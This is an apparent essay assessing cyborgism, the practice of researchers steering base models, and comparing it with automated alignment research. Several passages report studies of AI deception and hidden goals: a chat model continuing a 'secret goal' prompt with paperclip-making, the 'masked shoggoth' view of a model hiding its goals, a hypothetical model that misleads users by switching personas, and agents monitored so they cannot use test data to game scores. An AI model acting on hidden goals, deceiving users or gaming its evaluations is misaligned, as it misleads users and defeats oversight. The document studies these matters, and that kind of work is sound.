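The characters in a base model's stories have goals, even if the model has none. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt says that Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, and that there is something she does not know. In the model's continuation, David has been quietly pursuing the same job for months and writes a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. The model could not have written this without representing what David wants.

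A character in a research text can have goals too. Suppose our researcher generates a reply to her invented forum thread about the oracle. People who write such replies often want to defend an earlier proposal or promote their own school, and a simulated commenter with the same aim will pick evidence that supports it. The commenter's preferences then nudge the argument the way Dupuis and janus say an agent does, in a paragraph where the researcher chose none of the words. When janus argued with simulated alignment researchers, the purpose was to get their opinions.

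A simulated character's goals usually end when the researcher discards that branch of the text. But characters become more capable as models improve, because a better predictor can portray a more skilful person. GPT-3's characters became incoherent after a few pages, which limited how much they could influence a reader. A character who can sustain a clever argument for thirty pages has more opportunity to influence the researcher, who has to notice that the character is trying to persuade her.

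A text can also develop in a direction that none of its characters intend. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a helpful AI slowly becomes corrupt, like the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The AI becomes corrupt because of the plot, without planning to. This matters for cyborgism because janus deliberately embeds serious questions in stories. A researcher who explores a safe oracle through fiction will get many continuations in which it turns out to be dangerous, because stories about powerful machines tend to go that way. She could easily mistake this convention of the genre for a finding about oracles.

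*Cyborgism* offers a starting point for telling such a tendency from an aim, because an agent keeps returning to its preferred outcome, while a base model is easy to divert. A researcher could therefore move the same question from a story into an instruction manual, a legal contract and a set of exam answers. A convention of fiction should have little effect in the manual. If the text kept returning to the same outcome in every kind of document, even after she edited it away, an aim in the model would become a more plausible explanation.

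### What a simulator gets wrong

Several critics accept that base models are not agents but think the word "simulator" misleads people in other ways. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in 2022 that it is usually clearer to ask which token would come next in the training data. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, a forum post supporting her view, gives the example of a model writing reviews of nonexistent films as characters famous for their honesty. If the model were simulating these characters, one would expect them to say they had never heard of the films. The model writes the reviews anyway, because a text that begins as a film review almost always continues as one, whoever wrote it.

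This limits how much a researcher can control by choosing a character. If she prompts with a careful expert, she gets the kind of text that appears under careful experts' names. Where the prompt calls for a confident answer, she gets one even if the question has no answer. The document's format may affect the output more than the character's supposed honesty does.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* adds that a prompt corresponds to a distribution over all the processes that could have produced the text so far, which may include many different writers, rather than to one agent. When the researcher types "The trouble is", the model might continue as a sceptic, a crank or a student. Random sampling settles which writer she gets, often within a sentence or two, and after that she is choosing among continuations by that writer.

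The same post points out that a system can be very good at predicting text and very bad at generating it. For example, a document might give a 100-digit number and then its two 50-digit prime factors, which the writer could have chosen first and multiplied. A model reading the document cannot guess the first factor, but once it has seen that factor, it could in principle find the second by division, and so predict half of the answer well. Asked to generate the whole answer, the same model would write a wrong first factor and continue from there. The argument from training therefore applies most directly to a model reading human text, whereas a person using Loom mostly has the model extend its own earlier text.

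### Base models that have read about AI

Text from a language model also differs from human text, and a good enough predictor could detect the difference. It would then most likely continue with the sort of sentence a language model writes. janus reports that characters in the GPT-3 stories kept working out that they were in a simulation, and says that long interaction reveals "emergent situational awareness", meaning the text shows signs of reflecting how it was produced. This is weak evidence, because janus found the theme fascinating and was choosing the branches.

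The possibility is more serious for recent models. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the web contained no conversations with ChatGPT and little discussion of how such systems behave. A base model from 2026 has been trained on far more of both. If a prompt suggests that a machine is writing, the model will tend to write like the typical machine in this material, which is either a polite assistant or a villain from fiction. Marks and colleagues show such a stock character surfacing in a chat model. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

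Other research they cite suggests that a rough version of the assistant exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in chat models' internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The same direction was present in the base versions, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

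Marks and colleagues would like developers to use this deliberately, by writing stories about admirable AI characters and mixing them into the training text. That may well make assistants safer. It would also mean that a researcher who steers such a base model gets AI characters whose temperament a company has partly chosen. The model would still be predicting its training data, but its predictions would reflect some of the developer's preferences even without post-training.

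### Shoggoths and operating systems

In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat the chat assistant as a simulacrum, called the Assistant, whose traits are refined in post-training. They describe a range of opinions on whether the Assistant is the only thing in a chat model that has goals, and leave the question open.

In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a popular image of a tentacled alien holding up a friendly mask, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them, so it could one day drop the mask. The "operating system" view, at the opposite extreme, treats the model as a neutral engine that runs a simulation, with the Assistant as a person inside it. This is close to janus's comparison of the model to the laws of physics. In this view, post-training may change the engine, for example by adding a filter for sexual content,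 but does not give it goals.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. Neither character lies, but the user is still misled. This hypothetical example shows how a system could reliably serve a goal that none of its characters has.

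Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" outside the chat format. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text as if it came from a computer notebook file and wrote out the file's technical settings. A base model would do much the same. They take this as evidence against the stronger shoggoth views, because a shoggoth with goals of its own ought to show them outside the chat format too.

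The exception was a test with an imaginary coin. The prompt was an unfinished user message, so the model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's. The user promises to give the Assistant a probability puzzle if the coin lands heads, and to ask for a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message ends at "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions, which paired each of five tasks the Assistant likes with each of five it dislikes, once with the liked task on heads and once with it on tails. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

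A coin flip does not depend on what the Assistant prefers, so the post-trained model was predicting badly, with a bias towards outcomes the Assistant would like even though the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues offer explanations to fit each view. The model as a whole may have absorbed the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything it writes. For someone steering the model, the bias matters more than its explanation. janus's preference for base models has mostly seemed to be about variety, and this bias gives a second reason for it. The bias also means that a researcher cannot turn a chat model back into a base model just by leaving out the chat format.

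The base model result supports premise 5, but the test was narrow. Marks and colleagues chose tasks that the Assistant likes or dislikes, so a base model with some other preference would still have come out at 50%. The test also depended on a single word, whereas a tendency to steer arguments in a particular direction might show only over many pages. Anthropic tested its own model, and the result may not hold for other developers' models, which are trained on different text. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the wider question of where an assistant's goals come from.

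### The objection about control

In a comment on *Cyborgism*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger said he thought the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg was that we don't know how to say whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. Dupuis agreed that this was important and asked whether Krueger was more concerned about cyborgs than about other systems with a human in the loop. He said the whole point was to find systems in which the human remains fully in control, so the project had to answer the question of control. This reply is reasonable, but it treats control as something the project still has to achieve, whereas the post's definition of a cyborg assumes it.

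Further down the thread, a commenter listed three possible outcomes for someone who becomes a cyborg without understanding what they are doing: the person is in control, the machine part is in control, or it is somewhere in the middle. Someone replied that "something else" would be more accurate than "in the middle", and expected failure to look less like a struggle for power and more like a new goal that neither part had at first.

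Such a goal could arise unintentionally. Suppose the researcher slightly prefers vivid paragraphs and picks the most vivid of eight. The model treats that paragraph as evidence about the kind of document it is continuing, so the next eight are more vivid on average, and she again picks the most vivid. After ten rounds, a sober discussion of oracles has become a manifesto, though she never wanted one and the model had no preference either way. This would be a mild case of the unnoticed loss of human agency that Dupuis and janus warn about.

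The commenter who suggested a new goal still thought a cyborg would be easier to align than an independent AI in many ways, because changes would come gradually and a cyborg whose AI part is not an agent could not suddenly make itself far more powerful. The commenter expected human psychology to be the harder part.

Another commenter wrote that the claim that the human does the steering "captures an important truth" and was one of two main reasons to be excited about cyborgism, but "stated unconditionally, is false". Some steering also happens inside the model's contribution. The commenter asked how symmetrical the roles of person and model are, how that will change as models improve, and what to make of simulacra that plainly pursue goals. The commenter shared the hunch that cyborgism can strengthen human agency for a decade or more, but wanted it tested, and thought that some replies in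 the discussion, including janus's, had already refuted the strongest version of the claim.

### Three bits against two hundred

When a person and a base model share the steering, the person's choice of one paragraph out of eight supplies at most 3 bits of information. If the paragraph has 100 tokens and the model's uncertainty about each one averages 2 bits (a figure assumed for illustration), the paragraph holds about 200 bits, and the person's choice accounts for at most 1.5% of them.

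Most of those 200 bits come from the random draws, and chance steers nothing. The model's influence lies in what it makes improbable. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a paragraph of completely random tokens would hold 100 × log₂ 100,000, or about 1,660 bits. The model's probabilities reduce this to 200, so the contributions are roughly as follows:

| What settles the paragraph | Bits |
|---|---|
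| The model's probabilities | 1,460 |
| Random draws | 197 |
| The person's choice | 3 |

The researcher's three bits can matter more than their number suggests, because bits count alternatives without regard to their importance. Most of the model's 1,460 bits keep the spelling and grammar correct and the text on the subject, which she is glad to leave to the model. Much of the randomness decides between wordings that she would find equally good. Choosing whether the paragraph attacks or defends the oracle proposal takes only one bit, if both are equally likely, and she can use her three bits for choices like that.

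Her choices also add up, unlike random draws, because she makes them all with the same purpose. Ten choices supply 30 bits, enough to reach a line of argument that the model alone would produce about once in a billion attempts.

The person steering a base model cannot control everything at once. janus noticed this with GPT-3 and wrote that it was possible to constrain any variable, but only so many at a time. In one story, a character produced the operating manual for the loom. janus had steered towards a revelation that resembled the problem of building a better interface, but had not chosen the story around it, or even that the revelation would be a manual.

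### Who writes the menu

Choosing works only on what the model offers. The next table shows the chance that an idea appears at least once in a batch, depending on how often the model produces it:

| How often the model produces the idea | 8 continuations | 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% |

The coin test shows how a model's bias affects the options the researcher chooses from. With the base model, at least one of eight continuations would be "tails" 99.6% of the time. With the post-trained model, this would happen 8% of the time, and the researcher would usually see eight versions of "heads". She would still make each choice, but she couldn't tell from the screen that an alternative was missing.

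The researcher can also steer by typing her own text instead of choosing from the model's completions. If she writes a phrase to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, she adds about 10 bits of information, while choosing among eight paragraphs adds at most 3. janus's half-sentences and single words probably steered the text more than their length suggests, and the opening text has an even larger effect. But she can type only ideas she already has. Dupuis and janus want base models to supply the ideas a researcher lacks, and for those she depends entirely on the completions the model offers. She therefore has the most control over the direction of an argument she understands and the least over the content of unfamiliar ideas.

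The continuations a base model offers are biased, because some views are far more common on the web than others. These biases can hide an option from the user even though they don't serve any goal of the model's. One precaution is to generate from several prompts written from opposing points of view, since continuations that are rare after one prompt may be common after another. Another is to compare base models from different developers, which helps to the extent that their training data differ.

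### When the text steers the person

A person's own preferences can also change while she reads. A commenter named Flipnash, who had used language models in a similar way, described no longer feeling a barrier between thoughts and generated text, much as a player stops noticing a video game controller. Flipnash warned that this leaves people vulnerable to what characters say, and that models will continue a negative line of thought for as long as the person does. Flipnash added that combining this with lost sleep is unpleasant.

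janus replied with a yes, adding that the interfaces were designed to produce this effect, because a good interface should be invisible. janus also thought that one feature of Loom gave some protection. A person who sees several continuations side by side can tell that each is just one of many things the model might have written, and is less inclined to take it personally. Even so, janus admitted to still being affected by things that felt true, and expected the experience to become more absorbing and more troubling as models improved. In janus's view, only psychologically resilient people should become cyborgs.

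This exchange shows a tension in the plan. As steering the model becomes more a part of a person's own thinking, she has fewer occasions to ask whether an idea is hers. A clumsier interface that made her stop and read each paragraph as somebody else's work would give her less fluency but probably more control.

Krueger's question could still be tested with an experiment. Researchers could give several people the same opening about the oracle, secretly assign some of them to reach the conclusion that it is safe and the others that it is not, and ask readers to guess each person's assigned conclusion from the finished text. If readers usually guess right, the outcome depends on the person's aim. A third group with no assigned conclusion would show which conclusion the text reaches by default. Asking all the participants what they believed before and after would show whether the text had changed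 the beliefs of the people steering it. The experiment would detect a model that overrode its user on the question being tested, but not one that shaped a part of the argument that the experiment did not vary.

### No stable aims that oppose the user

It is more defensible to say that a base model has no stable aims that oppose the person using it than to say that it brings no aims at all to the work. Its text is full of characters who want things, and its plots and formats lead to some endings more often than others. But a character's goals end with the branch, a genre's influence weakens in another kind of document, and prediction training doesn't reward a model for carrying a goal from one text to the next. The researcher does carry her goals between texts, so she is the only participant who can steer consistently, even though much else affects the text.

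The narrower claim, that base models don't pursue a lasting goal across different texts, is nearly enough to support the method's safety, because Dupuis and janus mainly fear systems that pursue lasting goals against human wishes. It is not enough to support their stronger description of a cyborg, in which human preferences coordinate all of the thinking. The narrower claim rests on an argument about training and a few tests, so researchers would have to check it again for each new base model, especially as developers start choosing pre-training text for how it portrays AI systems. It would be strong evidence against the claim if a single base model kept steering stories, manuals and computer code towards the same outcome after people had repeatedly edited that outcome away.

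## The limit on speed when a person makes every choice

If the person is the only one who steers consistently, the work can go no faster than she can choose. For this reason, some readers of the 2023 post doubted Premise 6, that cyborgism would make research much faster. One commenter compared the problem to baking a cake, which needs half an hour in the oven even if a hundred people mix the batter quickly. The commenter thought the person limits the speed of cyborgism in the same way that the oven limits the speed of baking.

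### Amdahl's law

The commenter was applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of working time that a tool helps with, and k is how many times faster that share goes. The rest takes as long as before. If a tool does half of a researcher's work ten times faster, ten hours of work become five hours plus half an hour, so the speed-up is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. If the tool only generates ideas, and that is a fifth of her work, even instant idea generation would only cut ten hours to eight. The most any model could speed up her work this way is therefore 1.25 times.

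| Share of work helped | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Nobody has measured how much of alignment research consists of generating ideas. Wentworth spends far longer choosing a useful experiment than coding one, which at least suggests that choosing takes most of the time. Suppose an experiment takes two days to code and thirty to decide on. Instant coding would make the work 1.07 times as fast. Halving the time spent deciding, which is the part cyborgism aims to shorten, would make it 1.9 times as fast.

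Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may change it. In a later discussion of automated AI research, a commenter imagined two equally good lines of research that each take half of the researchers' time. AI makes work on the first line 30 times faster and doesn't help with the second. Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.9 times, but the researchers could drop the second line and put all their time into the first, perhaps for a speed-up of more than ten times. This only works if one kind of work can replace the other, and coming up with twenty new objections to a safe oracle doesn't replace finding out whether any of them is right.

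### The cost of reading

A model can write ten continuations in seconds, but the researcher still has to read them. If each has 150 words and she reads 250 words a minute, she spends six minutes reading to keep one paragraph. At that rate, she reads for an hour to produce a ten-paragraph argument. She could type 150 words in less than six minutes if she already knew what to say, so the method saves time only when the paragraph she keeps contains something she would not have thought of quickly herself.

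Reading time grows in proportion to the number of continuations, while the quality of the best one grows slowly. The last column is a perfect judge's average gain on a bell curve, in standard deviations:

| Continuations | Reading time per step | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 minutes | 1.16 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1.54 |
| 100 | 60 minutes | 2.51 |

Going from ten continuations to a hundred costs her another 54 minutes and gains less than one standard deviation, even with perfect judgment.

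She can skim by reading the first 30 words of all ten paragraphs and finishing only two, which comes to 540 words and takes a little over two minutes. But an opening sentence mostly helps her spot the bad paragraphs, and she will miss an idea that comes in the fourth sentence of a dull one.

A faster model hardly helps, because most of the time goes to reading. At AI Dungeon's 15 seconds a retry, ten retries one after another added two and a half minutes of waiting. Removing that wait entirely would make the step only 1.4 times faster. A better model does help, because the person needs to read fewer continuations. If three were as good as ten used to be, the reading would take less than two minutes.

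Once this time is counted, idea generation is no longer instant. If reading takes half as long as thinking up the ideas would have, k is 2, and a tool that helps with a fifth of her work gives a speed-up of 1.11. If reading takes twice as long, k is one half and the speed-up is 0.83, which means she works more slowly than she would without the tool.

### Guesses from 2023

The commenter who brought up Amdahl's law would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%. Under that law, a tool that completely takes over a third of the work can make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. The commenter doubted a gain that large because of the long tail, the many unusual parts of a job that a tool can't handle and a person still has to do. Someone replied that AI agents would eventually win, but that nobody yet knew how far human-steered AI could go.

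Wentworth gave higher estimates for tools in general. He thought a twofold speedup was plausible and a five- to tenfold speedup optimistic. These estimates cover only the steps that limit progress on the hard problems of alignment, since a tool may speed up coding or writing by more than that without bringing a solution much closer. He gave the same reason for a limit, that most of the important thinking still passes through a human user. He pointed out that Google search is useful but did not make researchers a hundred times more productive.

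According to the table, doubling the speed of research requires taking over half of the work entirely, and a tenfold speedup requires taking over 90%. Such shares are hard to reach under Dupuis and janus's plan, which rules out delegating whole tasks to the model. Wentworth thought that speeding up progress five or ten times by studying how good early-stage research works would involve most of the difficulties of reliably producing top-tier researchers. The tools he wanted to build were also quite unlike Loom. They would display what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while doing mathematics, or what a reader is likely to be thinking at each point in a draft.

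Another commenter on his post asked whether anyone knew of a single product that had tripled their research output. The commenter guessed that Google Scholar, or all mathematical software combined, had multiplied output by 1.3 to 2. To catch exaggeration, the commenter suggested asking whether three hours with the tool really beat nine without it. One person building tools for alignment research was aiming for at least ten times the output or, failing that, specific breakthroughs. All these figures are guesses, and the lower ones are more likely given the record of past tools.

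### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

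| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, which ask for open-ended content. The average gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

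Cyborgism combines creation with decision-making, since the researcher produces open-ended text by repeatedly choosing from a menu. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks go better because AI can fill in the routine parts, such as boilerplate in a document. Dupuis and janus want the model for its unusual ideas, so that explanation gives little reason to expect the same benefit from cyborgism.

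The last two rows are more encouraging for cyborgism. In one set of experiments with the same design, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the machine. A base model could not do alignment research on its own in 2023, so a competent researcher steering one was, like the people sorting birds, better at the task than the AI. She would lose that advantage on any part of the work where a model became better than she was.

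Most of these experiments measured quality and not time, and nearly all of them predate today's models.

### Timing developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR measured how long programming tasks took with and without AI. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had contributed to for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

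The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Checking the output seems to be part of the reason. With AI, the developers wrote less code and searched less, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Someone who steers a base model by reading ten continuations and keeping one rejects 90% of them and spends most of her time reviewing.

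The slowdown was also larger on tasks the developers knew better. Becker and colleagues treat such comparisons within their data as speculative, but this one raises a difficulty for cyborgism. Choosing well among continuations takes a deep understanding of the problem, and researchers who have it may gain the least from reading the continuations.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, or speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both estimates are compatible with a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and the real gain probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting jobs that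 would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected value to rise less than speed, since people use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as making an interactive dashboard for data that hardly needs one. People do change their mix of work, as the critic of Amdahl's law said they would, but partly towards work that matters less. Even the lower estimates may be too high, given how much the developers overestimated their speedup in 2025.

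Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed in a blog post that engineers would speed up by less than a factor of two even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code would be worth very little. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup could reach a factor of ten if that code made up 90% of the useful work.

The largest measured time savings come from people who hand over whole tasks. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its staff to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on work they gave to a coding agent in January 2026. It treats this estimate as an upper limit on their real gain. Running several agents at once may have raised the figure. A person steering a base model can't work on several texts at once in the same way, because each text stops when she isn't attending to it.

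All these people used chat models, coding tools or older prediction systems. Nobody seems to have timed a researcher steering a base model, so the evidence bears on premise 6 only indirectly. Still, it makes a large gain in ordinary research speed look unlikely, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression that they worked fast.

### Work that nobody could do before

Dupuis and janus could accept all of this, because their main hope was for new kinds of thinking. Amdahl's law doesn't apply to such thinking, because it compares the time a job takes with and without a tool, and this job would never get done without the tool. The meta-analysis also leaves out such work, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, since it covers only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone.

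The hope that human-steered base models will speed up alignment research is hard to refute, but so far there is little evidence for it. janus reported that GPT-3 gave little direct help with this research, though GPT-3 was weak by later standards. Better evidence would have to come from problems that people have already failed to solve. Suppose researchers steering a base model tried 30 open problems, each with a test of success agreed on in advance, and would have had a 2% chance of solving each one without the model. If the model didn't help, the chance of solving three or more would be about 2%, so even three solutions would be impressive.

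Success with a base model would show that the tool helps, but it might only save time. To test this, a second group could work on the same problems without a model and with ten times as many hours. If they solved the same problems, the model had only made the first group faster. If they didn't, the claim that the model makes new kinds of thinking possible would have its first real support. A third group using a chat model would show whether the benefit depends on using a base model. Loom saves the whole tree of text, so reviewers could also check whether the decisive step first appeared in a continuation or in words the researcher typed.

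People would struggle to agree on what counts as a solution in much of conceptual alignment research. The field's mathematical problems would be the place to start, because a program can check a proof.

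## Agentic execution as the rival strategy

In cyborgism, a person reads and chooses at every step, which limits how fast the work can go. Having AI systems do the choosing too avoids that limit. OpenAI was already planning such a strategy when Dupuis and janus wrote *Cyborgism*, and by 2026 researchers had tried the approach on real problems.

### A minimal viable product for alignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a minimal viable product for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. He wanted an AI system aligned just enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He reasoned that although people might never solve the whole problem themselves, they might be able to build a system that could.

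OpenAI's plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), had the same goal. OpenAI would train AI systems with human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate AI output, and finally train them to do alignment research. People would spend more and more time reviewing research instead of producing it. OpenAI thought this could work without fundamentally new alignment ideas.

The plan depends on the belief that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. Leike also thought the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, which contradicts premise 2. He asked what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. Loom users also generate many candidates and select among them, though in much smaller batches, and both methods depend just as heavily on the judge. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million ideas is on average about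 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose ratings correlate with true quality at 0.3 would pick an idea that averages only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, slightly worse than a perfect judge's pick from ten.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for this order of work in a 2025 essay, reasoning that an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the research system and use its help with the rest. If they couldn't, the research system might still get them there. Carlsmith's argument allows for people to keep reviewing the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

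### The guided missile

In *Cyborgism*, Dupuis and janus object that agents stay poor substitutes for researchers until they are nearly dangerous, and that improving them is capabilities research. They also argue that it is hard to make an AI system more useful without making it more of an agent.

A more accurate Wikipedia is more useful without being more of an agent. But most improvements to tools also make them more agentic. Dupuis and janus imagine someone designing a missile. The designer can improve its shape and aim it more precisely, but can't predict the wind or every vibration, so its accuracy is limited. An onboard computer that corrects the course removes that limit, but the missile then does some of the steering. Each such improvement makes sense by itself, and together they turn a tool into an agent.

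They expected cyborgism to face the same pressure. If a person supplies all the agency in a project, a record of her choices shows how to supply it. Someone will be tempted to train a model on that record to save her effort and expand the work.

Such a record would build up quickly. A Loom user who keeps one continuation out of ten marks it as better than the other nine, which gives nine comparisons of the kind RLHF uses. At ten choices an hour, five hours a day and 220 days a year, she would produce 99,000 comparisons. The Tülu 3 chat model was trained on roughly 300,000, so three Loom users could produce about as many in a year, though comparisons from the same batch overlap and teach a model less than separate ones.

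### Ten failures with a score

The claim that agents would stay poor substitutes was a forecast. The best evidence on it from alignment research is Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe in full. The failures include deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, the work went like this:

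1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five other agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored the result.
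5. The agent posted its score and code where the others could see them, then started again, for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five tests. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on each test, and the agents tried to raise that score. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so the agents had little reason to improve one test at the expense of the others. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

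On a test the agents never saw, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The chosen methods also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, agents running on the somewhat weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

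Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, measurement noise alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

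In another comparison, less favorable to cyborgism, Chen and colleagues found that 30 agent runs started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people supplied only a single idea at the start of each run and didn't steer afterwards. All the runs also began from a survey of human-written literature.

A wider range of ideas didn't help much either. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. Chen and colleagues then had a language model reject every proposal that wasn't new enough. The winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the main tests. In the behavioural audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So where a program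 can score a method in half an hour, many attempts at familiar ideas can achieve a lot.

Chen and colleagues call this filter "rejection sampling", the same term janus used for choosing continuations by hand. Their filter was a model, and training it required no log of a person's choices.

### Two questions without a score

Much research has no score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers, gave it to an agent, and asked an author of the original paper to grade the result. One question was how language models represent personas and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had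 six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and access to the open web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own early ones, but rejected both papers. They scored the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

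The agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and decided to write a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done, with 110 hours left. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human graders later found. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, saw the hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

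These agents had nearly the opposite problem from GPT-3, which drifted away from any goal. They held on to one for days and couldn't start afresh. Dupuis and janus had listed starting afresh as something a base model does better than a person, since a user can always replace the text it is given. But fixing a stuck agent may only take a person who reads its log on the first evening and sends it back to its second idea, and that person wouldn't need a base model.

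Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways. Still, the evidence comes from only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the team discloses that some members already doubted that AI was about to automate its own development. The team also couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities on this sort of research.

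### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person days. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

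That figure doesn't mean research went 3.1 times faster. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's time, as Amdahl's law implies. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

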